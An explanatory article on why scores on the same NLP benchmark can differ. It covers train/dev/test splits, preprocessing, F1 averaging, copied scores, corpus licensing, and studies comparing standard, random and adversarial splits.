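# Why scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable: dataset splits, preprocessing and development data

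## What makes two scores on one benchmark comparable

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers, together with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare programs that do the same job, such as translating news stories, finding company names in text or answering exam questions. The scores are listed in a table, and a reader concludes that a system scoring 80 is better than one scoring 75.

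A shared benchmark name does not make two scores comparable. Evaluators have published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same language model, LLaMA 65B from 2023, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common record format for such results, attributes the gap to differences in the software used to ask the questions and mark the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, warns more generally that people who use one name for a benchmark may run different versions of it or implement the same version differently.

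### Training set, development set, test set

Most of the systems in these tables learn from examples. Annotators mark the right answers in a body of text (a corpus), and a learning program adjusts the system until its answers match theirs. A system can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them, so researchers hold some back. They divide the dataset into a training set for fitting the model, a development set (also called the validation set) for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for measuring the final version. A particular way of dividing the dataset is called a split. Many research communities have settled on one standard split. Some researchers prefer random splits, usually several of them, so that they can average the results or check whether systems rank in the same order each time.

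Researchers need a development set because choosing the highest-scoring variant of a system favors variants that scored well by luck. Suppose a team builds ten equally good variants, and chance moves each one's score independently with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring variant will then appear, on average, about 1.5 points better than it is. *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) describes the older routine that kept this effect out of published results. Researchers compared all the variants on the development set, then ran only the best one on the test set to compare it with an existing system.

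Neural networks changed how researchers use development data. The networks learn in repeated passes over the training set, called epochs, and after too many passes they start to fit the quirks of the training examples. Researchers therefore score the model on the development set after each epoch and keep the version that did best. As van der Goot points out, this makes the development data part of the training procedure, and researchers make the choice again in every run. Once they have fixed their settings, some teams train the final model on the training and development sets together, a practice known as train+dev, which gives the model more examples. Two teams can therefore both report using the standard split but have trained their models on different amounts of data.

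### What preprocessing does to the text

Researchers rarely give a model a corpus as its publisher distributes it. Preprocessing is everything they do to the data first, and for language data that mostly means splitting up the text, discarding some of it and adjusting the labels.

Accuracy per word depends on what counts as a word. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an English sentence that has 16 words, or 18 if the comma and the full stop count. If a program labels each word with its part of speech and gets one of the 16 wrong, its accuracy is 15 out of 16, or 93.8%. Counting the two punctuation marks, which it would almost certainly label correctly, raises the accuracy to 17 out of 18, or 94.4%. The widely used Penn Treebank standard splits "doesn't" into "does" and "n't" but leaves hyphenated words whole. Chinese has no spaces between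 words, so the counts can differ more. The textbook shows a sentence meaning "Yao Ming reaches the finals" that has three words under one standard and five under another.

Sentence splitting can go wrong because a full stop may end a sentence, an abbreviation such as "Dr." or "Inc.", or both. If a script splits the text after "Dr.", the title and the surname end up in different sentences, and a model that processes one sentence at a time cannot connect them.

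Filtering removes items altogether. Researchers drop sentences that are very long, repeat others, or contain nothing for the model to find. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021), a survey of 769 papers, notes that teams commonly remove long sentence pairs from their training data and rarely describe the step.

Label mapping can also change what counts as an error. If annotators labeled cities and countries separately but a researcher merges both into "place", a model that mistakes France for a city is no longer marked wrong.

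All of these choices are legitimate, and most have a practical reason. But they change what the model has to do, and teams often make them independently, partly because some corpus licences forbid sharing a processed copy.

### Precision, recall and F1

For many tasks the obvious measure, the share of answers that are right, is close to useless. If one word in a hundred belongs to a company name, a program that never marks anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers who want to know how well a system finds things count three quantities instead: the true items it found (true positives, TP), the things it marked that were not true items (false positives, FP) and the true items it missed (false negatives, FN). From these they compute:

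- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the system's predictions that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the true items that the system found;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. For a system with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. Substituting the definitions of precision and recall gives F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

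Two scores that are both called F1 may still be computed differently. Researchers have to decide whether a system that marks only "England" in "Bank of England" has found the mention. They also have to decide how to combine results for different types of item. If a system reaches an F1 of 0.90 on 100 persons (90 found, 10 missed, 10 false predictions) and 0.30 on 10 places (3 found, 7 missed, 7 false predictions), pooling all the counts gives a micro-averaged F1 of 0.85. Averaging the two F1 scores gives a macro-averaged F1 of 0.60, and a table could label either figure "F1".

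### Six inputs to one score

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, describe the usual way to compare two systems, S1 and S2. Researchers split the annotated data G into G_train, G_dev and G_test, fit both systems on G_train, and optionally tune them on G_dev. They prefer S1 if and only if M(G_test, S1) > M(G_test, S2), where M is the metric.

The same G and the same M stand on both sides of the inequality, and the whole comparison hangs on that. When the two numbers come from two papers, each team has supplied its own G and its own M. Written out in full, a score is the result of six things:

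1. the test items;
2. the training items;
3. the use made of the development data;
4. the preprocessing;
5. the metric;
6. the model, meaning the design of the system and the way it learns.

As in any controlled experiment, a reader can credit a difference in scores to the model only if the other five match. Marie and colleagues treat the data and the method as independent variables, so an experimenter who changes both at once, even slightly, cannot tell which of them moved the score. *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!* (Taillé, Guigue and colleagues, 2020), a critique of published comparisons in one branch of text analysis, likewise calls the dataset "an integral part of the evaluation setting".

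Crediting a gap between two scores to the model requires matching all five inputs, and even then a small gap may be luck, because the test set is only a sample. What has to match also depends on the claim. A comparison meant to show that a new learning method is better must hold the training items fixed. If the question is only which of two finished products answers more questions correctly, the training data can be treated as part of the product. Today's large language models are usually compared this way, since their developers each train on their own collections. The test items, their preparation and the metric have to match in both cases. For language models, much of the preparation and scoring is done by the evaluation harness, the software that presents the items to a model and scores its answers.

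### The same model at 0.62 and at 0.80

An invented example shows how much a single mismatch can change a score. A test set of news sentences contains 100 mentions of companies. System A finds 80 of them. It also makes 80 false predictions, 60 of them in sentences that mention no company. Its precision is 80/160, or 0.50, its recall is 0.80, and its F1 is 160/260, or 0.62.

Now suppose the team's preprocessing script drops every sentence without a mention, perhaps to save training time, and the team runs the same script over the test set. This removes the 60 false predictions in those sentences. Precision rises to 80 out of 100, recall doesn't change, and F1 rises to 0.80, although the model is the same.

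Removing test sentences that contain no company names can raise a system's F1 but never lower it, because those sentences have no true mentions to find or miss, so the only predictions removed are false ones. The size of the gain depends on the system. Suppose a system finds 80 of 100 true mentions and makes 80 false predictions. If x of the false predictions fall in removed sentences, F1 is 160 / (260 − x), which ranges from 0.62 when x is 0 to 0.89 when x is 80. A system that rarely marks anything in sentences without company names gains almost nothing, while one that often does gains a lot, so readers cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every filtered score. The filter also requires the correct labels, which are not available when a system is used on new text.

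Another team tests a rival, System B, on all the sentences. System B finds 75 of the 100 mentions and makes 25 false predictions.

| System and test set | Found | Missed | False predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all sentences | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| A, only sentences with a mention | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B, all sentences | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

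A trails B by 0.13 on the same sentences, but the filter adds 0.18 to A's score. If A's team publishes the filtered score next to B's unfiltered one, A appears to lead by 0.05, and readers take the weaker system for the stronger one.

### Why readers assume that the rest matches

Researchers would typically have copied B's 0.75 into that table from an earlier paper and added their own row beneath it, because setting up someone else's system takes time and computing power, and its code is sometimes unavailable or undocumented. The table then looks as if it reports a single experiment on all the systems.

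Marie and colleagues measured how often machine translation papers compared their results with copied scores. Papers rarely did so before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. In those two years, 38.5% of papers argued that one method was superior although the compared systems had not used identical data. The survey's annotators left out every doubtful case, so they regard this figure as a lower bound. In the papers Taillé and colleagues examined, researchers also compared against reported scores and rarely tried to rebuild another group's system.

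Rerunning the competing system makes the comparison fairer and also tests the setup. If A's team had run B on its own filtered data, B would probably have scored above its published 0.75, and the discrepancy would have pointed to the filter. A copied score doesn't reveal such a problem or include B's individual answers, which a statistical test of the difference would need.

Reports on large language models also copy comparison scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models whose developers publish the trained weights, found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Eight reran the competing models under one setup. Copying is sometimes the only option, as the review acknowledges, because outsiders cannot run every model. It then matters a great deal whether the report marks which scores are copied. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report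 on a method for refining language models, is unusually open about its copied scores. An appendix gives the source of each one, includes only those whose benchmark version matches, and describes the table as a comparison with publicly reported results rather than one under a common setup.

Software can catch some mismatches. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed layer of explanatory notes for published results, automatically flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. F1 runs from 0 to 1, so the threshold is 0.05, and System A's scores of 0.62 and 0.80 would be flagged. But this works only if both scores are published. If A's team reports only the 0.80 and every later paper copies it, there is no difference to flag.

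## To 2016: standard splits, licensed corpora and shared scripts

The easiest way to test on the same items as an earlier paper is to reuse its split. Several standard splits in language research arose this way over some fifteen years, with little involvement from the people who built the corpora. In each of the three cases below, researchers drew a split for their own experiment and others copied it.

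### One newspaper, several splits

In the 1990s a research group could make its own split. In 1998 van Halteren, Zavrel and Daelemans, in *Improving Data Driven Wordclass Tagging by System Combination*, compared four taggers, programs that label each word with its part of speech. From every ten utterances in LOB, a million-word corpus of British English, they used the first eight for training, the ninth for tuning and the tenth for testing. They also adjusted the text, for instance by joining "n't" back onto the verb before it, and used a set of 170 labels. Their best single tagger got 97.43% of the test words right. They knew that this figure meant little next to another group's, and wrote that, as far as they knew, theirs was one of the first rigorous comparisons of taggers on one dataset under identical conditions.

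The Penn Treebank gave researchers a shared collection of American English, annotated for parts of speech and grammatical structure. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania distributes it. According to LDC (2022), the project ran from 1989 to 1996 and produced seven million words with part-of-speech labels and three million words of parsed text. Annotators also marked the relations between verbs and their arguments in over two million words, and hesitations and similar breaks in 1.6 million words of transcribed speech. Most published comparisons use only the Wall Street Journal part. Marcus, Santorini and colleagues (1999) report in *Treebank-3* that this part contains 2,499 stories, about a million words, selected from a collection of 98,732. The stories are divided into 25 sections, numbered 00 to 24.

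In 2002 Collins, in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, proposed a new way to train taggers and tested it on these stories. Collins trained on sections 00–18, developed on 19–21 and tested on 22–24. Gorman and Bedrick credit the standard tagging split to Collins and count 38,219 training, 5,527 development and 5,462 test sentences, or roughly 78%, 11% and 11%. Researchers were still reporting tagging scores on this split in 2018, and the later experiment with random splits used it for comparison.

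Even within the 2002 paper, section 20 was development text for tagging but test text for a second task, finding simple noun phrases. For the second task, Collins reused a dataset from 1995, training on sections 15–18 and developing on section 21.

Parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, has a different standard split of the same newspaper text. Researchers usually train on sections 02–21, develop on 22 and test on 23. Most parsers also assign part-of-speech labels, but their tagging accuracy is not directly comparable with a tagger's. A parser trained in the usual way has learned from sections 19–21, which tagging researchers use for development, and its developers have tuned it on section 22, which belongs to the tagging test set. The description "trained and tested on the Wall Street Journal, standard split" is therefore incomplete without the name of the task.

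Using the same section numbers doesn't guarantee the same text either. OntoNotes, a later corpus, re-annotates much of the same material but leaves out many sentences of financial news. When Gorman and Bedrick applied the tagging split to it, the test set had 4,059 sentences, about a quarter fewer than in the Treebank. Bies, Mott and Warner (2015) revised the Treebank annotation itself in *English News Text Treebank*. Their version has 1,203,648 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in 49,191 sentences, whereas Gorman and Bedrick's counts for the 1999 release add up to 1,173,766 tokens in 49,208 sentences. The extra 30,000 or so tokens can change a tagger's score, because accuracy is the share of tokens tagged correctly.

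Two groups using Treebank-3, released in 1999, may not have the same files. In October 2016 LDC added 252 Wall Street Journal files that had been missing from the release. Anyone who downloaded it earlier would have to check which sections are missing files.

### ACE 2005: a split from one paper, a script from another

ACE 2005 is a standard test for relation extraction, in which a system finds mentions of people, places and organisations and works out how they are related, for example that a person works for a company. *ACE 2005 Multilingual Training Corpus* (Walker, Strassel and colleagues, 2006) is the public release of the official training data for a technology evaluation held in November 2005, with about 1,800 files in English, Arabic and Chinese. It has no test set, so anyone who wants to report a score has to hold back some of the training data.

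It isn't obvious which files to start from. The English part has 666 files that annotators worked through once, 650 that they worked through twice, 535 in which they also resolved disagreements, and 599 in which they also standardised time expressions. The split researchers usually cite covers 511 documents.

That split comes from a 2014 paper by Qi Li and Heng Ji, who built a system that finds entities and relations together. They used 351 documents for training, 80 for development and 80 for testing, and counted 10,573 sentences, 38,367 entity mentions and 7,105 relations. In 2020, Taillé and colleagues had to go back to this paper for original statistics on the corpus.

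Two years later, Makoto Miwa and Mohit Bansal released the preprocessing scripts for their own system, and most later work on relations in ACE 2005 refers to these scripts. (Researchers who extract events from the corpus have used three different ones.) Taillé and colleagues ran Miwa and Bansal's scripts and got the same 511 documents as Li and Ji, with nearly the same number of entity mentions (38,370) and relations (7,117), but 37% more sentences (14,521).

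They think a different sentence splitter explains most of this. The counts are consistent with that, since splitting the same text into shorter pieces would barely change the number of mentions. But the totals for mentions and relations would also be the same if Li and Ji had dropped sentences that contain no mentions, and that kind of filtering can raise F1.

A shared script removes many differences of this kind, but everyone who uses it also inherits its mistakes. In *Autoregressive Structured Prediction with Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) were surprised that the pretrained model T0 did worse on ACE 2005 than T5, a pretrained model of the same size. They suspected preprocessing faults, including wrong sentence and word boundaries and inconsistent capitalization, but did not test this. If they are right, scores on the processed corpus are comparable with one another but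 partly measure how well a model handles these faults.

Later developers have sometimes included the split in the resource. According to *Automatic Content Extraction for Portuguese*, an entry in ISLRN, a register of language resources, the English data behind a Portuguese version of ACE 2005 has separate training, development and test sets.

### CoNLL04: two test sets under one name

Dan Roth and Wen-tau Yih introduced CoNLL04 in 2004. Its sentences come from the Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press and are labeled with four types of entity and five types of relation. Every sentence contains at least one relation. Roth and Yih counted 1,437 sentences, but later copies have 1,441. CoNLL04 is small compared with the other two corpora (see table).

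| Sentences in | Training | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, tagging split | 38,219 | 5,527 | 5,462 | 49,208 |
| ACE 2005, Li and Ji's counts | 7,273 | 1,765 | 1,535 | 10,573 |
| ACE 2005, Miwa and Bansal's scripts | 10,051 | 2,420 | 2,050 | 14,521 |
| CoNLL04, Gupta and colleagues' test set | 922 | 231 | 288 | 1,441 |

In 2014 Makoto Miwa and Yutaka Sasaki published results on one split of CoNLL04. In 2016 Pankaj Gupta and colleagues, who built on the same method, released a different split and also changed the scoring. They counted an entity of several words as correct if the system gave at least one of the words the right type, ignored the entity type "Other", and averaged F1 across types instead of pooling the counts as Miwa and Sasaki had. Researchers never agreed on a development set, so by default they train the final model on everything outside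 the test set.

Because two test sets are in circulation, readers depend on each paper to identify correctly the one it used. Giorgi, Wang and colleagues (2019) wrote in *End-to-end Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction Using Pre-trained Language Models* that they used the same test set as Miwa and Sasaki, but Taillé and colleagues noticed that the footnote to that sentence links to Gupta's repository.

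The mix-up affects one of the paper's main comparisons. Giorgi and colleagues averaged their F1 scores for entities and relations to get 78.15, and concluded that they had come within 0.2 points of the best earlier system, which scored 78.35. But Taillé and colleagues list that earlier system among those tested on Miwa and Sasaki's split. If the link is right and the sentence wrong, the two systems were tested on different splits.

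Gupta's test set contains 422 relations. If a system finds about two thirds of them, and we treat each relation as an independent draw, chance in the choice of sentences gives its recall a standard error of about 2.3 points. A gap of three points between systems tested on two separate sets of that size would be unremarkable. We therefore cannot tell from these figures which of the two systems is better, even before considering how they were scored.

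Copies of the same test set differ too. For the test set in Gupta's division, one group reported 7,384 tokens and Taillé and colleagues counted 8,336, although both found 422 relations.

### What an LDC licence allows

Taillé and colleagues could investigate CoNLL04 because other researchers had put processed copies online. They downloaded one and checked that it matched Gupta's split. The same check is harder for ACE 2005 and the Penn Treebank because their licences restrict sharing copies.

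Under the terms in LDC's *Licensing*, members follow their membership agreement and non-members sign a non-member agreement, unless the corpus has a special agreement that overrides both. Cost is a first obstacle to access. ISLRN's *ACE 2005 Multilingual Training Corpus* (2014) lists a non-member fee of $4,000, with a reduced rate of $2,000.

Under LDC's *Not-for-Profit Membership Agreement*, a university may use the data for language teaching and non-commercial research at sites it lists in the contract. It may include portions of a corpus in its own work products if these stay internal, but it has no other right to copy, redistribute, transmit or publish the material. A preprocessed copy of ACE 2005 looks like such a work product, since it consists of the corpus text split into sentences and words. The university can make one and train models on it, but it can't post the file with its paper.

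The agreement that LDC uses for one family of speech corpora bars users from passing the material "to others outside of User's research group" and makes no exception for other licence holders. Read strictly, it prevents users from sharing the material even with someone outside the group who has also paid for the corpus.

Some LDC terms do allow users to publish information about the text. Subscribers to LDC's online service may publish statistics, summaries and small excerpts. LDC's *User Agreement* for a collection of news text, some of it from Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, permits published analyses as long as nobody can reconstruct the text from them. These terms apply to particular products, but they suggest that researchers may publish scores, sentence counts, lists of document names and preprocessing scripts that contain only instructions.

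As a result, groups share their scripts but not the processed data. Each group licenses the corpus, runs the script and trains on the output. The outputs can differ because one group downloaded an earlier release, installed another version of the sentence splitter, changed a line of the script or filtered the result afterwards. Giorgi and colleagues took their ACE 2005 scripts from Miwa and Bansal, yet they reported 6,642 relations where Taillé and colleagues found 7,117, a shortfall of almost 7%. Taillé and colleagues could tell from the totals that the data differed, but not which relations were missing or which step had removed them.

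A reviewer has the same difficulty. Without a licence, the reviewer can read the script but has no data to run it on. With one, the reviewer can produce a third copy, but if its counts differ from the paper's, the reviewer still won't know what the group trained on. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, would show whether two copies are identical without disclosing the text, but not where they differ.

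The restrictions are defensible, because news companies own their stories, and Dow Jones, Reuters and the other owners would probably not have supplied text for anyone to repost. The licence also allows LDC to distribute a processed version itself, as it did with the revised Treebank of 2015, so that every licensee has the same file. But this takes time and money, so a group with a deadline will run the script instead.

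The arrangement is still in use. LDC's 2025 members had to submit a special licence agreement before they could download a corpus of underserved languages. LDC also announced in its February 2024 newsletter that it was withdrawing four corpora from its catalogue, so new groups can no longer order them from LDC to repeat an old experiment.

### Vanishing posts and patient records

Researchers often receive collections of social media posts and online videos as lists of identifiers, because the platform's terms or the rights of the people who posted the material restrict copying. Each group then downloads the items itself. Because users delete posts and platforms close accounts, a group that downloads two years later gets fewer items under the same dataset name.

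The loss can raise or lower a score. Suppose a system labels 800 of 1,000 test posts correctly, and 100 of the posts then disappear. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 77.8% if it had labelled all 100 correctly, and rises to 88.9% if it had labelled them all incorrectly. The missing posts are unlikely to be a random sample. In a dataset for detecting abuse, for example, moderators may well have removed the abusive posts first.

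In one respect these datasets are easier to repair than a licensed corpus, because a group can publish the identifiers of the items it tested on. If an earlier group has published its system's answer to each item, anyone can rescore that system on the items both groups had. But new groups can't get the lost posts, whereas they can still buy a licence for ACE 2005.

Privacy limits the sharing of patient records. Researchers typically have to sign a data use agreement before they receive hospital notes, even after the hospital has removed names, and they may not pass the notes on. Giorgi and colleagues used one such collection, the 2010 i2b2/VA corpus, in which annotators marked medical problems, tests and treatments and eight types of relation between them. The official split uses about a third of the data for training and the rest for testing. To get more training examples, Giorgi and colleagues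 pooled the two parts and ran five rounds, each with 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

Giorgi and colleagues reported a relation F1 of 63.02, compared with 76.40 for the earlier system in their table. They warned that the scores were not directly comparable, because the earlier system received the correct entities and only had to classify the relation between them. Their own model scored 72.03 when given the correct entities, so this difference in the task accounts for about nine of the thirteen points. The remaining 4.4 could come from the model, the new split or both. To find out, a researcher would have to obtain the records and run both systems on the same split.

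## From 2019: the dispute over fixed and random splits

In 2019 Gorman and Bedrick retrained several part-of-speech taggers on the same split, then changed the split to see whether the ranking would hold. For one pair of taggers, it did not. They recommended random splits, and researchers have argued about that advice ever since, partly because the two sides want to measure different things.

### Six taggers on the standard split

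Gorman and Bedrick picked nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, all presented by their developers as the best of their time. They considered only taggers whose software and additional data they could still get, but three (SVMTool, MElt and Morče/COMPOST) failed to compile or crashed. Gorman and Bedrick retrained the other six on the standard split of the Wall Street Journal text, which goes back to Collins's 2002 paper. Two matched their published accuracy exactly, the other four came within about 0.2 points, and the six ranked in the same order as in the published results.

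Some taggers next to each other in that order had very similar scores. The Stanford tagger labelled 97.35% of the test tokens correctly and LAPOS, from the same year, 97.22%, a difference of about 170 tokens out of 129,654. Gorman and Bedrick used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same items, to judge whether gaps like this could be due to chance.

The test ignores tokens that both taggers got right or both got wrong, because they favour neither tagger. Suppose 100 tokens remain, of which tagger A got 60 right and tagger B got 40. If the taggers were equally good, each of these tokens would be like a fair coin toss, and 100 tosses give a split at least as lopsided as 60 to 40 in about 5.7% of cases. Gorman and Bedrick used a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and lowers the figure to 4.6%. Researchers conventionally call a difference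 significant if this probability (the p-value) is below 5%, so A's lead would just count as significant with mid-p.

On the Penn Treebank, all the differences between the six taggers were statistically significant. On OntoNotes, a re-annotated version of much of the same newspaper text, the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS shrank to 0.05 points (p = 0.137), so its advantage was in doubt even on the original split.

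### Twenty random splits and the Bonferroni correction

Gorman and Bedrick distrusted the standard split for two reasons. Researchers who test on the same sentences for years may unintentionally adapt their systems to the quirks of those sentences. And a paper whose system fails to beat the record on the standard split rarely gets published, so lucky results are more likely to be published.

They therefore drew twenty random splits, each with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They retrained the taggers on every split and ran McNemar's test within each one.

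If two systems are equally good, the probability that at least one of twenty independent tests comes out significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test here needed a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. In the example with 100 tokens, a lead of 60 to 40 would no longer be significant, and tagger A would need at least 66. The correction keeps the probability of any false positive to at most 5% even when the tests are dependent, as they are here because random splits of one corpus share most of their sentences.

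The last two columns of the table give the number of random splits, out of twenty, on which each tagger significantly beat the one in the row above.

| Tagger | Standard split, Penn Treebank | Standard split, OntoNotes | Random splits won, Penn Treebank | Random splits won, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT (2000) | 96.46% | 96.22% | – | – |
| Collins (2002) | 97.14% | 96.79% | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS (2011) | 97.22% | 97.09% | 20 | 7 |
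| Stanford (2011) | 97.35% | 97.14% | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J (2016) | 97.42% | 97.42% | 19 | 20 |
| Flair (2018) | 97.74% | 97.90% | 20 | 20 |

The Stanford tagger significantly beat LAPOS on only one random split of the Penn Treebank and on no random split of OntoNotes. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that the Stanford tagger was "overfit to the standard split" and not a genuine improvement.

For OntoNotes the evidence is fairly strong, since the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS on 14 of the 20 splits. For the Penn Treebank it is weaker than "1 of 20" sounds, because the Stanford tagger did worse on only two splits. The order mostly held, and only the significance was lost. Some of that loss comes from the correction, because the significance threshold was 0.05 for the standard split but 0.0025 for each random split. A small but real lead can pass the looser threshold and miss the stricter one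 without any overfitting.

The ranking on the standard split was also mostly right. On the Penn Treebank, four of the five neighbouring pairs kept a significant difference on at least 19 of 20 random splits. Gorman and Bedrick suggested that researchers who want to establish a new record keep the usual evaluation and add random splits, with the Bonferroni correction.

### The reply: random splits flatter every system

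Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick attributed this to splitting the data by sentence rather than by article. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and only once in the test set. A random split scatters that article's sentences across the training, development and test sets, so many of the words in the test set also appear in training.

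In *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) objected mainly that users apply a tagger to new, unannotated text, which resembles the training data less than a test set drawn at random from the same corpus does. McNemar's test on random splits can show that one system is better on that corpus, but the result carries over to new text only if the corpus is representative of it.

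They measured the problem on seven language tasks, usually with one model per task. For each task they held back a new sample of similar text, such as tweets from the day after the training data ends, or news headlines from a later year. They compared scores on this sample with scores on the standard split, where there was one, and on three other kinds:

- random splits;
- splits that put the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, in the test set;
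- adversarial splits, which make the test set as unlike the training set as possible.

Finding the most dissimilar test set exactly would take too much computation, so they approximated it by picking one sentence at random, putting its nearest neighbours in the test set and training on the rest.

To compare scores across different test sets, they reported how much of a simple baseline's error the model removed. If the baseline scores p_b and the system p_s, the error reduction is (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b). A value of 1 means no errors left, and 0 means no better than the baseline, which for most tasks was random guessing. Søgaard and colleagues found the following (for translation quality the figures are prediction errors, so lower is better):

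| Task | Random splits | Adversarial splits | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Estimating translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

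Random splits gave higher scores than the new sample on all seven tasks. Adversarial splits gave higher scores on four and lower scores on three. Even the splits by sentence length, which test a model only on sentences longer than any it has trained on, gave higher scores on five tasks. Søgaard and colleagues concluded that benchmarks should have several independent test sets, and that where this is impossible, biased splits are a better substitute than random ones.

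The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the task. The two tasks about words in a sentence account for nearly nine tenths of the total squared error of the random splits. For both, the model trained on the Toronto Book Corpus and the new sample came from Project Gutenberg, which consists largely of older books, and it is debatable whether this is the same kind of text. For tagging, the new sample was English news from the Chinese agency Xinhua, and the researchers checked its similarity with a simple classifier. The classifier could tell the Wall Street Journal's development text from its test text 64% of the time and from the Xinhua text 69% of the time, so by this measure the new text was only slightly less similar. The researchers acknowledged that differences between annotators could also explain the tagging result.

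The study gave one example of a ranking that changed. Its tagger had a final layer that chooses the labels of a sentence jointly instead of one by one. Removing this layer lowered the score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the Xinhua text from 0.927 to 0.930, a significant improvement. A researcher relying on random splits would have kept the layer. The study could not measure how often this happens because it used a single model for most tasks.

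### Testing both claims in nineteen languages

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, compared models on morphological segmentation, the task of dividing a word into its meaningful parts ("avocados" into "avocado" and "s"). Using four models let them study rankings. The data covered 19 languages from ten families, and ten of the languages are indigenous or endangered.

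For each language, Liu and Dorr set aside 10% to 50% of the words to stand in for new data. They split the rest 9 to 1 into training and evaluation sets, three times at random and three times adversarially. They repeated this for ten different set-aside samples of each size, then checked whether the scores and the ranking on the evaluation set matched those on the set-aside words.

When they set words aside at random, random splits predicted the scores on those words almost perfectly, and the best model scored 0.80 on both. This was bound to happen, since both sets were random draws from one dataset. The test was more informative when they chose set-aside words that were unlike the rest. Random splits then overestimated the F1 score by 0.15 on average and adversarial splits by 0.09, which agrees with Søgaard and colleagues.

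Random splits predicted the ranking of models slightly better than adversarial splits did, although they gave a worse estimate of how well a model would do. With random splits, the four models ranked the same on the evaluation set and on the unlike words in 78.67% of cases, against 75.79% with adversarial splits. When the words were set aside at random, the figures were 91.47% and 90.26%.

The advantage in ranking is small, and the models were easy to rank because the best one led the next by about 0.12. Liu and Dorr also counted the two most common orders as the same because they differ only in two models with similar scores. All the "new" words came from the original datasets, since they found no second source for these languages. They explicitly did not extend their conclusion to other tasks.

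### How much repetition helps

Repeating an experiment on more random splits makes the average more stable, but each new split helps less than the one before. Xue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *We Need to Talk About Reproducibility in NLP Model Comparison*, attributed this to the overlap between training sets. When every split puts most of the corpus into training, any two training sets are largely the same, so their results tend to be too high or too low together.

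They proposed blocked 3×2 cross-validation, a design with less overlap. The researcher cuts the corpus into four equal blocks and pairs them in the three possible ways: 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, 1 and 3 against 2 and 4, and 1 and 4 against 2 and 3. For each pairing, the model trains on one half and is tested on the other, then the halves swap roles. This takes six training runs, and any two training halves from different pairings share exactly one block.

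Xue and colleagues compared two nearly equal models on each of three tasks. They first established which model was better by averaging scores over 1,000 random resamplings. For finding names in news text, for example, the F1 scores were 89.38 and 89.20. They then ran each evaluation method 1,000 times and counted how often it ranked the better model higher.

| Method | Semantic roles | Names | Chinese phrases |
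|---|---|---|---|
| One random 8:1 split | 64% | 68% | 59% |
| Six random 8:1 splits, averaged | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| 3×2 blocks, averaged | 66% | 83% | 100% |
| 3×2 blocks, majority vote | 69% | 90% | 96% |
| 3×2 blocks, mixture | 71% | 94% | 100% |

The majority vote gives each item the most common label from three models trained on different halves. The mixture, which Xue and colleagues recommend, uses whichever of the two block estimates shows the larger lead of model A over model B. That helps in this experiment because A is the better model in every task, but a researcher who doesn't know which model is better would be favouring whichever one was called A. The majority vote favours neither model, and it still beat six random splits on all three tasks, though only narrowly on two of them.

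Xue and colleagues call the single-split method "standard splits", but they drew a fresh random split each time. Their result shows that one split is unreliable for detecting a very small difference, and it doesn't measure the effect of reusing the same test set for years. They note that when one model is much better than the other, every method detects the difference.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured what additional splits are worth. If σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ the covariance between the scores of two splits, the average of K splits has the variance

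σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K.

The first term shrinks towards zero as K grows. The second approaches τ, because all the splits reuse the same finite dataset. By an old rule of thumb, using more than five splits adds little when a fifth of the data is held out for testing. Eve and colleagues found larger gains on real image and text data. In the best case, an estimate from twenty splits was as stable as one from a single test set about eleven times larger.

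Training the model several times on a fixed split, a common practice with neural networks, averages out the randomness of training but not the effect of which items happen to be in the test set.

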